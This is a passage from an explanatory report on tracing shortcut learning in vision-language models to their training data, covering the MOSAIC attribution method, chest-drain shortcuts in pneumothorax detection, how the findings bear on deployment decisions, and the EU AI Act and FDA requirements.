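$Q_A$ contains the eigenvectors for the inputs, and $Q_S$ contains those for the output gradients. The formula rotates the gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each entry by the curvature in its direction, and rotates the result back. The "eigenvalue correction" computes the curvatures Λ from the gradients of individual examples instead of from the two small matrices. λ is the damping constant.

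Yao and colleagues first tried other approximations. With the raw Hessian, the ten most influential examples after 10 solver steps had none in common with the ten after 160 steps. A method based on the gradients of 32 examples gave very stable rankings, but only because it hardly changed the gradient, which made it close to a plain comparison of gradients. Stability alone therefore does not show that a ranking is informative.

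In small models where the researchers could compute the exact curvature, EK-FAC's results were almost identical to it, with cosine similarities of at least 0.997. This supports the curvature approximation, but not the assumption that influence predicts the results of retraining. Even with EK-FAC, scoring every example would take too long, so MOSAIC first selects candidates whose gradients resemble the answer's. An example that this filter rejects can't appear in the results, however influential it was.

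### Tests on two models

Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-4-E2B using three datasets: VizWiz (captioned photographs taken by blind people), CheXpert (chest X-rays and reports), and GQA (questions about everyday pictures). They fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, then froze the model and trained the autoencoder.

Inserting the autoencoder barely changed the models' performance. Gemma's accuracy on GQA, for example, fell from 59.1% to 58.7%. The latents were also more localised. On GQA with Qwen, a latent was active in 12.0% of an image's patches, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary autoencoder. This shows that the penalties worked as intended, but not that the latents were active in the right regions.

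The researchers then ranked latents by their total influence over the selected training examples and removed the top ones. On GQA with Gemma, removing 256 latents changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% when they ranked latents by activation. Keeping only the top 64 preserved 75.0% of the answers, compared with 48.3% for the activation ranking. All four percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, so they probably come from 60 questions. Even with so few questions, the difference between 23 changed answers and 5 is too large to attribute to chance.

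These results show that the highest-ranked latents affect the answers, but not that the training examples taught the model to use them. The influence ranking may have done better only because it uses gradients, which the activation ranking doesn't. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) found a similar advantage in a language model without any training-data attribution. It replaced the latents most important to one question with those of another question about the same text, and checked whether the model answered the second question. Choosing latents by gradient worked better than the baseline, although the best score was only 10.21%. A fairer test of MOSAIC would compare its ranking with one based only on gradients of the answer.

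Another experiment recalculated the influences without the image. The table gives rank correlations between the results with and without the image. "Overlap" is the number of training examples selected in both cases, divided by the number selected in either.

| Dataset and model | Overlap | Latents | Examples selected in either case | Examples selected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | 0.599 | −0.564 | 0.260 |
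| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | 0.543 | −0.755 | 0.183 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | 0.584 | −0.793 | 0.279 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | 0.571 | −0.774 | −0.063 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | 0.737 | −0.606 | 0.570 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | 0.795 | −0.797 | 0.850 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that removing the image reorders the training examples far more than it reorders the latents. The strongly negative correlations overstate the contrast. They are calculated over examples in either selection, and an example missing from one presumably counts as zero there. If two equally long selections have no examples in common, the rank correlation between the sizes of their scores is about −0.86, whatever the scores are. For examples in both selections, the correlation is usually positive. The experiment does show that the two selections had few examples in common, and the filter based on gradient similarity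 chooses the examples before EK-FAC is involved.

### What the tests leave open

The appendices contain a case much like grass and cows. For a photograph of eye drops on a wooden table, some latents responded to the bottle and others to the wood. Some of the training examples that most influenced the answer for a medicine bottle also showed a wooden tabletop. Yao and colleagues describe the wood as faithful context because the table is in the picture, but a model can also use grass that is in the picture as a shortcut for recognising a cow. They would have to remove the wood and check whether the model still recognises the medicine to find out whether the wood is a shortcut.

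The paper doesn't test MOSAIC on a planted shortcut, so nobody knows how often it would find one. The researchers also leave stronger checks against retraining to future work. In an earlier study of induction heads, Chen and colleagues showed that removing influential training data changed how the heads formed. A similar experiment with MOSAIC should be feasible, because fine-tuning a model of this size with LoRA takes far less computation than pretraining CLIP.

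MOSAIC traces only the fine-tuning data. If Qwen learned to associate cows with grass during pretraining, MOSAIC will still return the fine-tuning examples that best match the answer, and they may look like the source of the association. LoRA adjusts the model only through small added matrices, while the influence estimate covers about 600 million parameters, so the estimate may attribute changes to the fine-tuning data that fine-tuning could not have made.

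Latents have limits as units of attribution. Yao and colleagues note that one latent may mix several concepts, and that the results can depend on the dictionary size and the choice of layer. When they moved Gemma's autoencoder from layer 19 to layer 12, accuracy on GQA fell to 33.2%, below its level before fine-tuning. Even in a suitable layer, the reconstruction loses some information, and any cue that the latents don't capture will be missing from the explanation. On VizWiz with Qwen, inserting the autoencoder raised the loss from 1.85 to 2.03.

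A latent's name is another weak point, because people usually choose it by looking at what activates the latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, showed that such observations generally can't determine what changing the latent will do. For example, if the "cow" and "grass" latents are always active together in the available photographs, a model that uses only the "cow" latent can give the same answers as one that uses only the "grass" latent. No statistic based on those photographs and answers can then distinguish the two models.

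Guo and colleagues tested this on language models by switching off individual latents. In cases where the output score changed, gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time. A linear probe was correct 17% to 35% of the time. The probe may have done badly partly because it read only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for latents active only elsewhere. The result supports MOSAIC's use of gradients, and it is a reason to test a "grass" latent by changing it before relying on its name.

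### Reading a "cow" answer: a hypothetical example

In the earlier example, the model calls a horse in a meadow a cow. Suppose that MOSAIC ranks a fine-tuning photograph of a cow in a pasture first, with the caption "A brown cow in a green field". Its influence on the answer "cow" is −0.50, where negative values support the answer. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Latent | Animal region | Ground region | Caption | Total |
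|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Grass | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| Fence | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| All others | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

The contributions add up to −0.47. The missing −0.03 is the error of the straight-line estimate, though a small gap doesn't guarantee each entry is accurate. Unlike the ranking, the table indicates that the photograph makes the model more likely to call this horse a cow, mainly because of the grass on the ground.

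The link between this one training photograph and this one answer is still only a hypothesis. The developer can first switch off the grass latent while the model processes the picture of the horse. If the answer changes to "horse", the model was using that latent. She can then give the same picture to the version of the model from before fine-tuning. If that version also answers "cow", the association probably comes from pretraining, and the pasture photograph at most reinforced it.

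If the mistake appeared only after fine-tuning, she should next add up the grass latent's contributions over many training examples, with separate totals for cows on grass and other animals on grass. A training photograph of a horse in a meadow also activates the latent but should count against "cow", so a single total could be close to zero even if the model depends heavily on grass. Finally, she can fine-tune the model again with more photographs of horses in meadows, or fewer of cows in pastures, and check whether it still calls the horse a cow.

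## Using the findings in deployment decisions

A developer who has found a shortcut, and perhaps the training images that caused it, still has to decide what to do with the model. So does a deployer (an organisation that uses the model, such as a hospital that buys software for reading X-rays). A shortcut doesn't always make a model unusable, so the decision depends on how many mistakes the shortcut will cause in use, how much harm they will do and whether anyone will catch them.

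### Matching the evidence to the decision

Before acting on a suspected spurious correlation, a deployer needs to know whether the cue and the answer are correlated in the training data, whether the model relies on the cue, and how often the cue will be missing or misleading after deployment. After any repair, the deployer needs to test the model again.

For a model that detects a disease, she can estimate how many patients the shortcut will cause it to miss each year:

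$$M=N\,\pi\,q\,(s_1-s_0)$$

To estimate how many more patients the model misses because of the shortcut, the hospital can multiply the number of diseased patients whose images lack the cue by the drop in the detection rate when the cue is missing. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 X-rays a year, 1% show the disease, and the model detects 90% of cases with the cue and 70% without it. If 10% of the cases lack the cue, the model misses four more patients a year because of the shortcut. If 90% lack it, the model misses 36 more. False alarms caused by the cue appearing without the disease need a separate estimate.

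| What the evidence shows | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The training data contain the correlation, but nobody has tested the model for it | Test the model; if it is already in use, monitor its accuracy with and without the cue |
| The model relies on the cue, but the cue rarely fails in use and mistakes do little harm | Use the model and monitor how often the cue fails |
| The cue fails in a setting that the deployer can name in advance | Restrict use to other settings |
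| The cue fails in individual cases that staff or software can recognise | Send those cases to a person |
| The developer has traced the shortcut to data that she can change | Retrain the model, then test it again |
| Mistakes are serious and nobody can recognise the affected cases, or the repaired model fails its test | Withhold the model |

These matches are judgements, since what counts as rare or serious depends on how the model is used. Training-data attribution directly informs only the decision to retrain. To restrict or withhold a model sensibly, a hospital needs to know how often the cue fails among its own patients, but it doesn't need to know which training images led to the shortcut.

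### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A model can therefore learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. But the patients who most need the model's help haven't been diagnosed or treated yet, so they have no drain.

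In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested whether six medical VLMs use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. They measured performance with an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on X-rays with drains than on those without. CXR-CLIP did not, but this isn't evidence that it is robust, because its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

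The models' performance also varied with patients' age, and less so with sex or race. Results for Asian patients and patients aged 18 to 25 were often extreme, probably because few patients in these groups had each disease.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze its image encoder and trained linear probes on the activations to detect pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14, a public set of chest X-rays. The final probe's AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. Earlier researchers had found a much larger gap in an ordinary classifier, 0.940 compared with 0.770.

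The small gap between MedCLIP's scores on images with and without drains is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain, so every image in the "drain" group has one. A model that relied only on drains would therefore score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. A better test would compare patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax, because such a model would rank every one of these pairs incorrectly.

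Pedersen and colleagues also found that the probes' confidence differed between groups only in the later layers, as it had for small planted shortcuts in earlier experiments. This is consistent with the model using the drain as a shortcut. But the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local feature, and a model might detect it late. Editing a drain into or out of the same X-ray would be a more direct test. Comparing X-rays of one patient before and after treatment would be less conclusive, because the treatment also changes the lung.

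The test images give a first estimate of how often the cue fails:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,692 | 973 |
| No pneumothorax | 10,494 | 12,437 |

The drain is missing from 37% of the images with pneumothorax, and a drain appears in 46% of the images without pneumothorax. The second figure is less certain because it comes from an automatic drain detector. Neither figure would apply to a hospital that wants to find pneumothorax in new patients, because nearly every case there would lack a drain. In that hospital, q in the formula above would be close to 1 instead of 0.37.

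For that hospital, the evidence justifies withholding the model until someone has tested it on enough untreated patients. Having a person review every X-ray without a drain would not help much, because that would cover 52% of the images in this test set and almost all new patients.

Such a rule also needs a reliable drain detector. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that the detector had labelled "no drain". This kind of mistake only gives staff extra work, but if the detector reports a drain where there is none, the patient who most needs a doctor's attention is left to the model. Referring uncertain cases instead is also difficult, because Sourget and colleagues found that MedCLIP and two other models gave probabilities around 0.5 for every image, and Pedersen and colleagues found that their probes were overconfident.

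The hospital could use the model only on follow-up X-rays of patients with drains. Because all these patients have a drain, its presence can't help the model identify which lungs are still collapsed, and the relevant AUROC is 0.840. The hospital would still have to use X-rays from such patients to set the alarm cutoff, or the model might flag a collapsed lung in most of them.

### Testing before and after a repair

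A model may fail at a diagnosis so completely that there is no point in testing it for a shortcut. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models that write text about X-rays. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, missed all 432 cases of pneumothorax. On one X-ray, Qwen explained in anatomical detail why the lung was not collapsed. The whole test had 6,048 items, so missing all 432 would lower overall accuracy by only about seven percentage points. A deployer should therefore check accuracy on each diagnosis before comparing patients with and without a cue.

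A repair for one group can harm another. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) fine-tuned several models on a balanced set of chest X-rays. Fairness across diseases, ages and genders improved for GLoRIA but got worse for the other models. The experiment with coloured patches in skin images showed that even a repair aimed at a known cue may not be enough.

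The new test also needs enough patients in the affected group. If a model detects 70% of the 973 pneumothorax images without a drain, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues also tested MedCLIP on PadChest, a Spanish dataset. Only four of the 82 pneumothorax images in the test set came from one of the two scanner makes, so detecting one more or one fewer of them would change the detection rate for that make by 25 percentage points.

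### What practitioners want from attribution

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people to find out what training-data attribution would be used for. The interviewees worked with machine learning in fields such as healthcare, recruitment and self-driving cars, and none was familiar with attribution. Those who only used machine-learning systems mostly had little interest in training data or no time to look at it. The developers considered data problems a main cause of errors and thought attribution could help with debugging.

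The researchers then surveyed 31 developers, asking them to explain one mistake by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. The developers used a mock-up of an attribution tool that let them choose how to define an influential training example. In 39% of cases they chose the effect of giving the example more weight, in 38% the effect of removing it, and in 23% the effect of changing its label. These differences were not statistically significant, so the survey did not show that developers preferred the usual definition, which is based on removal.

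The preference for groups was much clearer. Nobody chose to see just one training example, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the most the tool could show. The participants wanted an overview of the error, though some also wanted to keep the number of examples manageable.

In their comments, developers often suggested adding data. Nguyen and colleagues counted 26 such answers, compared with 11 consistent with removing a group. Ranking existing images can't supply the missing X-rays of untreated patients. One interviewee in healthcare preferred correcting data to removing it, because medical data is hard to obtain. Participants also wanted reliable scores and a way to tell whether a repair would change the model's other behaviour.

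The study was small, and the researchers recruited many participants through their own contacts. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most, so their choices may not reflect a general preference. Even if people want a tool, they may not be able to use it well. In the 200-person experiment with dog breeds, influence rankings did not help people tell a faulty model from a sound one.

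*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for writers whose work trains language models and for the people who use those models. It proposes that writers, users, publishers and AI companies negotiate what attribution should achieve in each field, then test whether it achieves that. The paper, presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, is conceptual and does not report a user study.

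Wührl and colleagues give "grass is green" as an example of a common fact that needs no attribution. But someone investigating why a model mistakes grass for a cow needs to trace such ordinary associations. Crediting authors and diagnosing shortcuts both require access to the training data, which, as Wührl and colleagues point out, commercial language-model services do not disclose.

### When the training data are closed

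The training data is public for some VLMs, including the CLIP encoders trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B. OpenAI has not released the training data for its CLIP models. For other models, only part of the training data is available. A developer may have all the examples used to fine-tune a model built on OpenAI's encoder, for instance, but not the encoder's original training data.

| What an outsider can access | What she can do | What remains unknown |
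|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Edit the cue in test images and compare the answers | Which internal concept carries the shortcut |
| Its activations as well | Use RaVL, probes or sparse autoencoders to look for cues | Which training data taught it the shortcut |
| Its weights and fine-tuning data | Count the cue, attribute answers to examples, and fine-tune again without them | What the model learned in pretraining |
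| All its training data and code | Study every stage of training | The effect of removing pretraining images, unless she can afford to retrain |

The first row may be enough for deciding whether to use a model. If a hospital can show a closed model the same X-ray with and without a drain, it can test the model's reliance on drains. It can then use a labelled sample of its own patients to see how often that reliance will matter. The hospital needs the developer to find and repair the source of the reliance.

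Even when the training data are public, it can be hard to tell where a correlation came from. MedCLIP's developers trained it on four named datasets, including CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and Pedersen and colleagues then trained their probes on NIH-CXR14. The probes may have learned from NIH-CXR14 to rely on drains, or MedCLIP's encoder may already have linked drains to collapsed lungs. The drain counts above cover only the test images, so measuring the correlation in either set of training data would require labeling the drains there first.

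When a model's training data are closed, an outsider can study a similar public dataset to find cues worth testing. For example, word counts from LAION-400M helped predict the mistakes of a model that used OpenAI's encoder. A researcher can also train a new model on the public data, then remove the suspected images and retrain it. Comparing the two versions can show that such images create the shortcut in the new model, but not that the closed model learned it the same way or even saw those images.

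### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires developers to trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples. The AI Act does require that training data for high-risk systems meet quality criteria and that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to meet set quality criteria. Providers, the companies that place such systems on the market, must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases likely to affect people's health and safety, violate their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A shortcut that makes a model miss untreated patients could plausibly count as such a bias. Attribution might help a provider find the source of the bias, but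 the law does not prescribe a method.

The European Union's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to test for such biases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends this permission to deployers. A hospital may therefore be able to use data on patients' ethnicity to check a model's accuracy in different groups, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

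The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the EU's rules on medical devices, so the later date applies to most X-ray software that counts as high-risk.

The amended Act may also help companies that build on someone else's model. If a company turns an AI system into a high-risk one and becomes its new provider, the original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and access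 they will provide, but neither requirement guarantees access to training images.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can include large VLMs, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The summary's main purpose is to help people enforce rights such as copyright, and the Act calls for it to be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". A summary might therefore show that a model was trained on chest X-rays, but not how many of them showed a drain.

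This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendment did not postpone these obligations. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries, none from a major provider.

The US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers should include in applications to market medical devices with AI, and gives an example of a model card, a short description of a model for its users. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. The FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda.

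The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on changing an AI medical device after approval. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a model, and how it will test them. A manufacturer that expects to repair shortcuts could include a test on X-rays without drains. The guidance is non-binding, but a hospital can ask for the results of such a test before it buys the software.
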